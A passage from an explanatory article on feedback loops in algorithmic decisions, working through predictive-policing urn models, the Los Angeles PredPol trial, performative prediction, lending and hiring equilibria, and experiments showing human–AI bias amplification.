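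In that result, the algorithm reproduced bias without a feedback loop, because its choices did not yet affect the records. The researchers added the loop in a second run. Each day, they increased the number of recorded crimes in the flagged areas by 20%, as if the extra officers had made extra arrests, and used the enlarged records for later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for flagged areas and the rest of the city then kept growing, and it became wider than in the first run.

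The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, not how much more they find. The estimate of drug use is also open to doubt. Oakland may differ from the country as a whole, and people do not always use drugs at home. Replying to critics in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum states that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession rather than dealing, and argues that most drug use happens indoors. An error in the estimate would weaken the claim that the police records were biased to begin with, but it would not affect the second run, which did not use the estimate.

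### An urn with equal crime rates

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a simpler model that can be solved exactly. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every recorded incident in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A.

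The goal is to send patrols to each area in proportion to its crime. In the model, officers have no prejudice and discover crime at the true rate of each area they visit, which makes this goal easier to reach.

Suppose that a visit to either area has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime, and that the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones. The officer goes to A 60% of the time and is equally successful in both places, so the next new ball has a 60% chance of being red. After that ball, the expected share of red is

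0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

The share can rise or fall by chance, but it has no tendency to move towards the correct value of 50%. Each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills, so the share eventually settles. If the urn starts with *n*_A red balls and *n*_B black ones, the final share is a random draw from a Beta(*n*_A, *n*_B) distribution, whose average is the starting share, *n*_A / (*n*_A + *n*_B).

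If the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, the final share of red averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If it starts with 60 and 40, the average is the same but the standard deviation is only 5 points. A longer history therefore makes the result more predictable, but not more accurate. If prejudiced policing produced the original 60:40 split, an unprejudiced officer who follows the urn will tend to preserve it, entrenching the bias. An officer who instead chose the area by tossing a fair coin would collect equal records from both and learn that their crime rates were equal.

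### Ten per cent against eleven

Now let the crime rate be 10% in A and 11% in B. If *x* is the current share of red balls, the urn gains red balls at a rate of 0.10*x* and black balls at a rate of 0.11(1 − *x*). The share of new balls that are red is

0.10*x* / (0.10*x* + 0.11(1 − *x*))

At *x* = 50%, 47.6% of new balls are red, which happens to be the correct share of patrols for A (10/21). But once A's share falls to 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls are red, and at 10% only 9.2% are. The new balls always contain a smaller share of red than the urn does, so A's share keeps falling.

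The share can settle only where the new balls match the old ones. Setting the expression equal to *x* and simplifying gives

*x*(1 − *x*)(0.11 − 0.10) = 0

so *x* must be 0 or 1. A share of 1 is unstable, because a single black ball is enough to restart the drift. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of red falls to zero with probability 1, so in the long run every patrol goes to B. A difference of one percentage point in crime becomes a difference between all of the policing and none.

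This drift can be very slow, however. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and the officer makes one visit a day, the drift alone would take about 37 years to bring A's share from 50% to 40%. Luck would matter more than the drift over any period relevant to a police chief. The loop runs faster if the areas differ more, if officers discover several incidents a day, or if the system stops using old records, as PredPol's does.

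### What residents' reports change

Real systems also learn from incidents that residents report, which come from both areas regardless of where the officer is. Suppose the true crime rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, residents report crime at those same rates, and the system gives discovered and reported incidents equal weight. The table shows the average number of balls that are added each day.

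| Officer visits | Added for A | Added for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 discovered + 0.05 reported = 0.10 | 0.10 reported |
| B | 0.05 reported | 0.10 discovered + 0.10 reported = 0.20 |

If the officer goes to A with probability *x*, A gains 0.05 + 0.05*x* balls a day on average and B gains 0.20 − 0.10*x*. The urn settles when A's share of these gains equals *x*:

*x* = (0.05 + 0.05*x*) / (0.25 − 0.05*x*)

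This rearranges to *x*² − 4*x* + 1 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √3, or about 0.268. Area A gets 26.8% of patrols, although its share of crime is 33.3%. The size of the error depends on how much weight the reports carry.

| Weight on reported incidents | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 26.8% |
| 90% | 32.5% |
| 100% | 33.3% |

Reports also make the starting records irrelevant in the long run. If the two areas have equal crime rates, even a small weight on accurate reports eventually brings the patrols to an even split, whatever the old records contained. If the rates differ, the patrol split still exaggerates the difference. Ensign and colleagues point out that this is a problem because the software's forecasts are useful only when areas differ.

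### The Oakland figures

To see how the urn behaves with realistic numbers, the researchers took three areas from Lum and Isaac's data: the two with the most recorded incidents and one they picked at random.

| | Busiest area | Second busiest | Random area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents at the start | 609 | 379 | 7 |
| Estimated drug incidents per day | 3.69 | 2.82 | 2.36 |

The busiest area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random area, but only 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. If the police divided their patrols in proportion to drug use, the busiest area would get 56.7% of them when paired with the second busiest and 61.0% when paired with the random area.

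Ensign and colleagues simulated each pair 1,000 times over 1,000 days, and gave every ball a 1% chance of vanishing each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. When the urn was updated only with discovered incidents, all patrols ended up going to the busiest area in both pairs. When reported incidents got equal weight with discovered ones, the busiest area still received too many patrols. Under the formula for the mixed urn, that area gets about 60% of patrols in the first pair and 66% in the second, so including reports removes most of the error.

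They then replaced the urn with PredPol's own algorithm and ran it for a simulated year, 300 times. Its forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct shares, although they did not converge on one area as neatly as the urn did.

### Discarding records to correct the forecast

An area's discovered incidents depend on both its crime rate and how often officers go there. The researchers' correction cancels out the patrols. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball, and adds a new ball to the urn only if the second ball is the other colour. When the crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, the daily chances of adding a ball become

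- for A: *x* × λ_A × (1 − *x*)
- for B: (1 − *x*) × λ_B × *x*

Both expressions contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so new balls are added in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, however unevenly the patrols are divided. With rates of 10% and 11%, A now ends up with the correct 47.6%.

For example, suppose two areas, A and B, both have a crime rate of 10%, and over 1,000 days the officer spends 900 in A and 100 in B. The officer discovers about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The system discards 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves about nine from each.

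Discarding 82 records out of 100 wastes data, so statisticians more often keep them all and divide each by the probability that an officer was there to record it. This is called inverse-probability weighting. A's total becomes 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100, and B's becomes 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100. Survey researchers have used this method since the 1950s as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and lenders can correct for rarely approved types of borrower in the same way. The drawback is that each record from a rarely visited place has a large effect on the total. One extra discovery raises B's total by 10 but A's by only about 1.1.

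If the system also uses residents' reports, Ensign and colleagues filter only the incidents that police discover and give full weight to reports from the area that had no patrol that day. A police department could apply this correction without access to the software's code, since it changes only the input data. In the simulations, both the urn and PredPol then fluctuated around the correct shares, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy.

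The correction requires every area to have some chance of a patrol. In the simulation, the officer chose an area at random, with probabilities that followed the forecasts. A department that sends officers only to the highest-ranked boxes discovers no incidents in the others, so to use the correction it would have to deliberately send some patrols there, a form of exploration. It would also need to know where its officers actually went.

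Officers must also be equally likely to discover a given crime in either area. If they search people more readily in A, or if A's residents use drugs on the street while B's use them indoors, a visit to A will produce more records for the same amount of crime, and the correction will preserve that difference. The researchers acknowledge that their solution might fail if this assumption is false.

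Finally, crime rates in the model do not depend on patrols. If officers deter crime, the areas they visit most will have less of it to discover, which would weaken the loop.

### The objection that PredPol did not predict drug crime

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, responded to the Oakland study in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* (2016). He said the company avoided predicting drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods, and that it relied on reports of crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft.

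PredPol's record on keeping drug crime out of its predictions is mixed. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the things the software could predict for the San Francisco police. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, found in 2021 that some departments had used the software for drug offences, including Piscataway, New Jersey, where it made nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions. MacDonald replied that the company advised departments against this use but left the decision to them.

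The objection is a good one where departments followed the advice. Victims usually report burglaries and car thefts themselves, so the mixed urn models those forecasts better than the Oakland simulation does, and its errors are much smaller.

But the mixed urn assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, and several studies reviewed by Isaac contradict that. Baumer and Lauritsen (2010) used a national survey of American victims from 1973 to 2005 and found that people told the police about only 40% of non-lethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes. Non-white victims were less likely to report than white victims. Desmond and colleagues (2016) estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police beat Frank Jude.

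Unequal reporting distorts forecasts even without a feedback loop. If two areas have the same amount of crime but residents report twice as much of it in one area, a system that uses only reports will send that area two-thirds of the patrols indefinitely. If minority neighbourhoods report less of their crime, the system will send them too few officers rather than too many, which may surprise critics of predictive policing.

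Reports may also depend partly on patrols. Levitt (1998), also in Isaac's review, found that a 10% increase in a city's police officers per head was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. That would create a weak feedback loop, in which more policing leads to more reports and so to higher forecasts. The Milwaukee result suggests that aggressive policing can reduce reporting instead.

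### The Los Angeles experiment

The only randomised evidence on race comes from Los Angeles. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed arrests from a trial in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time to spare. On days selected at random, the boxes came from PredPol's algorithm, and on the other days they came from a crime analyst who used all the intelligence and technology available to the division. The officers did not know about the difference. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

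The table adds up the three divisions. It adjusts for North Hollywood's smaller number of algorithm days.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| **Arrests across the divisions** | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black | 41% | 41% |
| Latino | 45% | 46% |
| White | 14% | 13% |
| **Arrests inside the boxes** | 169 | 326 |
| Black | 49% | 56% |
| Latino | 40% | 34% |
| White | 12% | 10% |

The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. But police made only about 500 arrests inside the boxes, so the test could easily have missed a moderate shift. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, because recorded crime in the boxes also doubled. The ratio of arrests to crimes stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in Foothill,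 from 14.9% to 8.5%.

Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version that Brantingham and Mohler are co-founders and directors of PredPol. The study's design is still strong for testing whether the algorithm changes the racial pattern of arrests compared with an analyst.

Isaac disputes the result, noting that most of the arrests were unrelated to the forecast crimes. In Foothill, for example, property crimes made up only 10.7% of the arrests in the department's records. He also divides the arrests by each group's population and finds a significant increase for Black residents inside the boxes. This second argument is weak. A division's population is the same on both kinds of day, so dividing by it cannot change how much a group's arrests rose. It only gives small groups more weight in the test. The large increase he reports in Foothill is from two arrests of Black people to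 nine. Isaac cautions that these totals ignore changes over time.

The experiment leaves open the question of a feedback loop, mainly because of its control condition. Every division used a map, and the analysts, like the algorithm, worked from police data, so any bias in those data could affect both sets of maps. Equal results would then mean that the algorithm was no worse than existing practice, which may have had a feedback loop of its own.

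The daily switching also hides the effect of a loop. If officers using the algorithm's map record an extra crime on Monday, that record joins the division's history and can influence Tuesday's map, whether the algorithm or the analyst draws it. The loop would affect both kinds of day, so comparing them would cancel it out. A test for a loop would need to keep each division on one method for months and measure whether the divisions' records diverged.

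The trial also used reported crimes as its data, so the extra arrests inside the boxes had little chance of feeding back into the predictions. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department uses arrests or discretionary offences instead. They add that their study cannot show whether the arrests were biased in the first place.

### Millions of real predictions

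The Markup came closer than the Oakland simulation or the Los Angeles trial to showing how departments used the software once it was an ordinary product. Its reporters compared 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021 with census data on block groups, which are areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. The technology site Gizmodo had found the predictions on an unprotected server.

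In 32 of the 38 places, the most-targeted block groups had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. In 28, the least-targeted block groups had a higher share of white residents. In 27, low-income households were over-represented in the most-targeted block groups. The pattern was consistent but not strong everywhere. Within a typical jurisdiction, the number of predictions had a correlation of 0.16 with the Black population, 0.14 with the Latino population and −0.26 with the white population.

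The software made an unusually large number of predictions for some places. In Jacksonville, Texas, it forecast assaults at one public housing complex 3,276 times in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. The company said Jacksonville had caused repeat predictions by setting up too many shifts.

MacDonald said the wider pattern arose because residents of those neighbourhoods reported more crime. The Markup could not test this, because it had no independent measure of crime and could not check whether the predictions came true. The disparity is clear, but the data do not show how much of it reflects real differences in victimisation. A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders had found a similar disparity. It estimated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white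 residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to narrow the gap with some loss of accuracy, but the company did not adopt it.

There is little evidence that these predictions changed policing. Across the departments that supplied arrest data, the reporters found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to less than 2% of predictions, according to logs that may be incomplete. The inspector general for the Los Angeles police found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the locations. Predictions cannot create a feedback loop through patrols if officers do not act on them. The Markup's data are good evidence that a deployed system reproduced an existing pattern, since the most-targeted areas already had higher arrest rates, but they do not show that the system made the pattern worse.

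### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

PredPol's company, which had renamed itself Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023, and the police technology firm SoundThinking began taking over its engineers, patents and customers. SoundThinking sells a similar tool called ResourceRouter. In a press release, SoundThinking (2025) announced that the tool's customer base had more than doubled in 2024, and linked the demand to staff shortages. A public database of police technology lists users in North Carolina and Massachusetts, in Atlas of Surveillance's *Rocky Mount Police Department* and Atlas of Surveillance's *Worcester Police Department*. (Some places restrict or ban such tools.)

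SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter FAQs* describes daily forecasts for all "Part 1" crimes, an FBI category that includes murder, robbery, assault, burglary and theft but not drug offences. The software assigns patrols for each shift and beat, and SoundThinking promotes it as a way to direct where and when officers go and how long they stay. Residents report most Part 1 crimes, so these forecasts should be less prone to a runaway feedback loop than those in the Oakland simulation. But if officers follow the assignments more faithfully than Plainfield's did, any loop will be more likely to operate.

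Other new uses rely on information about people. A September 2026 post under Techdirt's *predictive policing* tag quotes a 404 Media investigation into US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. Drivers rarely report themselves for carrying something illegal, so almost everything the police learn comes from the cars they choose to search. If the units use the findings from those searches to select the next drivers, their data will resemble the urn that contains only discovered incidents.

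## How decisions change the people they judge

In the policing models, crime rates stay fixed and only the records change. Other decisions change people's skills, finances or willingness to take part, which can make a mistaken prediction come true. These loops are hard to detect because a developer who compares the predictions with what happened will find that they match.

### Employers who expect less

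Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed how this can happen to two groups that start out identical. In their model, employers choose which workers to put in a demanding, better-paid job. They see each worker's group and test result, but not whether the worker has the necessary skills. Workers decide beforehand whether to acquire those skills, which is harder for some than for others. Employers judge individuals partly by their group's average, which economists call statistical discrimination, though they dislike neither group.

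The paper includes a simple version in which the test has three possible results. The numbers here are illustrative:

| | Clear pass | Unclear | Clear fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled worker | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Unskilled worker | 0% | 30% | 70% |

An employer gains 1 by giving the job to a skilled worker and loses 2 by giving it to an unskilled one. Everyone with a clear pass gets the job and nobody with a clear fail does. A worker with an unclear result is worth the risk only if they are at least two-thirds likely to be skilled. By Bayes' rule, that requires at least half of the worker's group to be skilled.

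The job is worth 1 to every worker, and workers' costs of acquiring the skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of workers who acquire the skills therefore equals the amount by which having them raises the chance of getting the job.

- If employers accept unclear results, skilled workers always get the job and unskilled workers get it 30% of the time. Skills add 70 percentage points, so 70% of workers acquire them. Since 70% is more than half, employers are right to accept unclear results.
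- If employers reject unclear results, skilled workers get the job 40% of the time and unskilled workers never do. Skills add 40 points, so 40% of workers acquire them. Since 40% is less than half, employers are right to reject unclear results.

If employers start with a high opinion of group A and a low opinion of group B, 70% of group A and 40% of group B become skilled. This confirms both opinions, so the difference persists. Employers then give the job to 79% of group A and 16% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.2.

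This trap is harder to escape than the one facing a lender who never learns about the people it refuses, because the lender would discover its mistake by making them a few loans. An employer who tries out some group B workers with unclear results will find that only 57% are skilled, and will lose money on them. Employers as a whole would gain if group B moved to the better outcome, but Coate and Loury point out that no single employer can bring this about, because workers don't know which employer they will meet. A vendor whose model screens applicants for many employers would have more influence over what workers expect.

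### When equal hiring rates backfire

Coate and Loury then asked what happens if the government requires employers to give the job to both groups at the same rate. They proved that the rule is guaranteed to eliminate the stereotype under some conditions, for example if the test reveals little about skills. Under other conditions, the stereotype can persist or get worse.

In the numerical example, the outcome is worse if group B makes up less than about 19% of workers. Employers must raise group B's acceptance rate to 79%, and the cheapest way is to leave group A's standard alone and lower group B's. Because they believe only 40% of group B are skilled, they have to accept every group B worker with an unclear result and half of those who clearly fail. Skills now add only 35 percentage points to a group B worker's chances, so only 35% acquire them. Employers have to lower the standard again,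 and the skilled share of group B eventually settles at 30%. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium.

These theorems describe idealised workers, and real people may respond differently. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) had participants act out the model in a laboratory. The experiment easily reproduced the good outcome, in which the rule removes the stereotype, but not the patronising one. Participants acquired skills more often than the theory predicted, which the researchers attribute to a preference for certainty.

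A rule requiring employers to treat equal test results equally would avoid the problem in theory, because both groups would have the same reason to acquire skills. Coate and Loury set this option aside because a regulator can't see everything that an employer relies on. This difficulty is smaller when a program makes the decision, since a regulator can enter the same test result for both groups and compare the program's decisions.

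### A price that causes the default

Predicting that a borrower will default can also make default more likely, if the lender responds by charging a higher interest rate. Pagan and colleagues illustrate this outcome loop but don't measure it, though simple arithmetic shows how it could last.

Suppose a lender must earn 5% on its money and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. It needs to charge 16.7% interest if 10% of a group default (0.9 × 1.167 = 1.05), and 50% if 30% default (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). Suppose also that 10% of the group default at any rate up to 20%, and that 30% default at rates between 20% and 60%, because some can't afford the larger repayments.

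A lender that expects 10% of borrowers to default charges 16.7% interest, and one that expects 30% to default charges 50%. In each case, the expected share of borrowers defaults. If one lender holds the first belief about group A and the second about an identical group B, its records will support both beliefs, even though 20 of every 100 borrowers in group B default only because of the higher rate. No outcomes are missing from the data, so a correction for selective labels would not help. A rival could break the loop by offering group B a rate of 17%, but only if it doubted the default records.

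### Why accuracy is not enough

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such cases. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcomes that it concerns. Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the population that results from using it. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on a person *z*. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the population that it produces:

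PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over D(θ)

Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the people. Ordinary retraining ignores the second effect. It takes the population that the last model produced and finds the best model for it:

θ_next = the θ′ with the lowest average of ℓ(*z*; θ′) over D(θ_last)

A model is at a stable point if retraining it on data from the population it has influenced leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards around a single minimum) and a small change in the model changes the population only a little. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

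The lending example breaks the last condition, because defaults jump when the interest rate passes 20%. It has two stable points, and the lender's first belief determines which one the lender reaches. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, also notes that retraining can settle at different stable points depending on where it starts.

Stability means only that no other model would predict better for the population that this model has produced. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that predictions at a stable point match the outcomes they cause rather than past data. The lender that charges group B 50% passes this test, because it forecasts that 30% will default and 30% do. The test does not compare that default rate with the rate for the same borrowers if they were charged 16.7%.

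A stable model may still have a high performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives one case in which the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the best one, and another in which retraining converges on the model with the highest risk of all. Even the model with the lowest performative risk may be unjust, because the loss usually measures error rather than harm. Suppose the loss is squared error, and 10% of borrowers default at a low interest rate but 30% default at a higher one. Correct forecasts would have average losses of 0.09 and 0.21, so the lower interest rate gives the lower loss. But a rate so high that every borrower defaulted would allow a perfect forecast, with a loss of zero.

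### People who stop taking part

Decisions can also change who is judged later. Pagan and colleagues describe a college whose low admission rate for one group discourages its members from applying the next year. The group may eventually disappear from the applicant pool.

The impact ratio can stay the same even when many members of one group stop applying. Suppose a college admits 300 of 500 applicants from group A and 150 of 500 from group B, a ratio of 0.5. The next year, a random half of group B's potential applicants don't apply, and the college admits 75 of the remaining 250. The ratio is still 0.5, although the college admits half as many students from group B. If the weakest candidates stay away instead, the ratio will improve.

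When users abandon a product, the developers lose their data too. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled products such as speech recognisers, which developers retrain on data from current users. The expected number of users in group *k* changes from one round to the next as follows:

λ_k(next) = λ_k × ν(R_k) + b_k

Here R_k is the product's average error for the group, ν(R_k) is the share of users who stay at that error level, and b_k is the number of newcomers in each round. Suppose that 1,000 people from each group join every round, and that the share who leave equals the error rate. A group with a 20% error rate settles at 5,000 users, and a group with a 40% error rate settles at 2,500. The second group then supplies a third of the training data, even though the same number of people from each group try the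 product.

A product that starts out fair can become unfair through chance alone. In one of the paper's examples, a product gives every user the same number, but half of them want −1 and half want +1. The error is the squared distance from what the user wants, and the share who stay is *e* to the power of minus the error. The best single number is 0, which gives everyone an error of 1 and keeps 37% of each group. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the retrained number moves towards it and more of its members stay. A small imbalance grows by about 10% per round (a factor of 3/*e*), until the product serves only one group.

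Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a fair balance is unstable if two effects are strong enough together: improving the product for one group makes it worse for the other, and users leave because of errors. They also simulated a classifier that began with similar, high accuracy for two groups of equal size. In most runs, accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. The same number of newcomers joined each group throughout, so this result doesn't depend on the assumption that helped shrink group 2 in Pagan and colleagues' simulation.

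To find out how people react to errors, the researchers had 1,000 online workers copy tweets using a keyboard with autocomplete. They had trained versions of the autocomplete on sets of tweets that were between 10% and 90% African American English. The workers then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. These answers came from people using a working tool, but people may not do what they say they will, and the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were copying. The researchers then simulated how the number of users would change over time, because a live experiment would have cost too much.

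### The delayed impact of fairness rules

Developers often try to correct a disparity by equalizing selection rates. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies how such a rule affects the group it is meant to help, using bank loans as the main example. A loan to someone unlikely to repay can harm the borrower, because a default lowers their credit score.

In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. A borrower whose chance of repaying is *ρ* can therefore expect a change of

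75*ρ* − 150(1 − *ρ*) = 225*ρ* − 150

points, which is positive if *ρ* is above 67%. The bank is more cautious. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it profits only when *ρ* is above 80%. Borrowers between 67% and 80% would benefit from a loan on average, but a bank that maximises profit turns them down.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, for example, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 75% chance, 20 have a 60% chance and 40 have a 40% chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

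| Share of the group who get a loan | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +14.3 |
| 60% | +11.3 |
| 79% | about 0 |
| 100% | −12.8 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. They prove that if people with higher scores gain more from selection, the curve rises to a single peak or plateau and then falls. A rule that raises lending from 20% to 40% helps the group. Raising lending to 79% leaves the average score unchanged, and raising it further lowers the average score.

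When selection rates must be equal, a group's position on this curve depends on the other group. If a bank would normally lend to 85% of a much larger group, it will lose less profit by making bad loans to the small group than by refusing good customers in the large one, so it will raise the small group's rate to almost 85%. Small groups run the same risk in Coate and Loury's model, for the same reason.

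The researchers tested the theory on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003, using a population of 18% Black and 82% white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, a rule requiring equal selection rates for both groups lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times as much as that profit, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone and the rule did not lower their average score. A second rule, which equalised selection rates only among people who would repay, never lowered Black borrowers' average score in these simulations. In theory, it can also lower a disadvantaged group's average score, and can even lead a bank to lend less to that group than it would with no rule.

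The scores and repayment rates are real, but the researchers assumed how many points people gain or lose. They also assumed that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average and that the bank knows each person's chance of repaying. If a bank instead underestimates a group's chance of repaying, as a model trained on prejudiced decisions might, it already lends to too few people in that group. Liu and colleagues show that a fairness rule is then more likely to help.

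### Stable outcomes that each favour a different group

In Coate and Loury's model, both groups can reach the good outcome together. That may be impossible if the same evidence means different things for different groups. Researchers at Microsoft Research give an example in an article on their paper *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2020). A university selects students by SAT score, and qualified students score above 1,200 in one group and above 1,500 in the other.

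The university begins with a threshold of 1,400. Students in the first group have less reason to become qualified, because they could become qualified and still miss it. The next year, fewer of the applicants who score between 1,200 and 1,500 are qualified, so the university raises the threshold to 1,500, which discourages the first group further. A threshold of 1,200 would instead favour the first group. The university would admit unqualified students from the second group, who would then have less reason to become qualified.

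The researchers find that differences of this kind tend to produce several stable outcomes, each favouring a different group. Using a separate rule for each group can help, but it can also do harm if no rule can identify qualified people without error. A group that starts with few qualified members may then stay that way, even though a shared rule would have increased their number. In Coate and Loury's model, employers trap group B in this way by holding it to a separate, stricter standard.

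### When a fairer rule also makes more money

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, looked for conditions in which a fairer policy is better for both the lender and the applicants once people have reacted to it. Their main theorem concerns a policy that reduces the burden on the worse-off group without lowering anyone's acceptance rate. It shows that a lender should give fairness more than a token weight when lending to someone at the break-even point makes that person, on average, less costly to the lender in future than refusing them would.

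For a lender that counts only the profits and losses on its loans, this is true whenever repaying one loan makes a borrower more likely to repay the next. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 5, so the lender breaks even on average if a borrower has an 83% chance of repaying. If that borrower repays and returns with a 90% chance of repaying again, the second loan earns an average of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The lender can refuse borrowers who defaulted, so the first loan is worth about 0.33 in later profit (0.83 × 0.4).

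Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants using the same credit data as Liu and colleagues. When repayment added 75 points to a borrower's score, for any fairness weight below about 0.19 there was some higher weight that helped the lender, the applicants or both, and hurt neither. At 0.19, the score Black applicants needed for a loan fell from about 655 to 580, while the score white applicants needed did not change. This fits the rising part of the outcome curve, where a moderate increase in lending helps the group.

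The lender's gain disappeared under a policy that tried to equalise the two groups' rejection rates. That policy also raised the threshold for white applicants, from about 600 to 700 at one point, and the lost profit on this larger group outweighed the gain.

In another simulation, a model became more accurate by harming people. Scores could never rise, and they fell by 150 points after a default. The researchers judged the lender by its accuracy, counting both bad loans and wrongful refusals as errors. Lending to slightly more Black applicants made the model more accurate afterwards, even though it reduced the group's average chance of repaying. Many of the new borrowers defaulted and their scores dropped, so the model was then correct to reject them, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

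### The missing field evidence

None of these studies follows real people through a full cycle. The two lending studies start from real credit scores but simulate only one round of changes, and the autocomplete study measured reactions but simulated their long-run effects. Hashimoto and colleagues say researchers have observed feedback loops in credit markets, citing a 2017 study by Fuster and others, but Liu and colleagues say the same study uses a static model without feedback.

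A lender could test for the price loop by randomly varying the interest rate among borrowers with the same score and comparing default rates. Loops that work through skills or participation are harder to test because the people who matter most to the test may never apply, which would leave them out of the institution's own records.

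## When people and new models learn from a model's output

A biased model can also bias the people who use it. Managers who work with a screening tool for a year may come to favor the same kinds of applicants, and their decisions will then remain biased even after the company stops using the tool. New models can pick up the bias directly if they are trained on synthetic data, which is text, images or labels produced by an earlier model.

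### How a 3-point bias became a 15-point one

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces. Each group appeared for half a second, and the participant said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

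The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on new groups of faces. It classified 65% of the groups as "more sad". To find out why the bias had grown, they also trained the network on other sets of labels.

| Training labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 3 points | 3 points |
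| Participants' answers | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers that lean slightly towards "more sad" | 3 points | 50 points |

The bias grew more when the labels were noisier. If the labels are random, the faces don't help predict them, so the network is most accurate when it always answers "more sad", which matches 53% of the labels. Participants' answers were correct only 63% of the time, so the faces were of some help, but the network could still improve its accuracy by leaning towards the more common answer. The imaginary company's threshold turned a slight preference into complete exclusion in the same way.

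Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. They first did the task alone until their answers were balanced, with 49.9% "more sad". For each of the next 300 groups, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. The answers they gave before seeing the network's also drifted, from 51% "more sad" in the first block of 50 groups to 61% in the last.

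Other participants had human partners, whose answers were "more sad" 55% of the time. Glickman and Sharot also misled two groups of participants about who their partner was.

| Partner | What participants believed | "More sad" answers, first to last block | Answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 51% to 61% | 33% |
| AI | Human | 51% to 55% | 17% |
| Human | AI | 49% to 55% | 32% |
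| Human | Human | No significant change | 11% |

People deferred to a partner mostly because they thought it was an AI. The drift in their first answers depended on both the partner's label and its actual answers, which were more biased when they came from the network.

The experiment tested two links of a feedback loop, from people to a model and from the model to other people. Nobody retrained the model on the last group's answers, so the results do not show whether the bias would have kept growing.

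### Moving dots and financial managers

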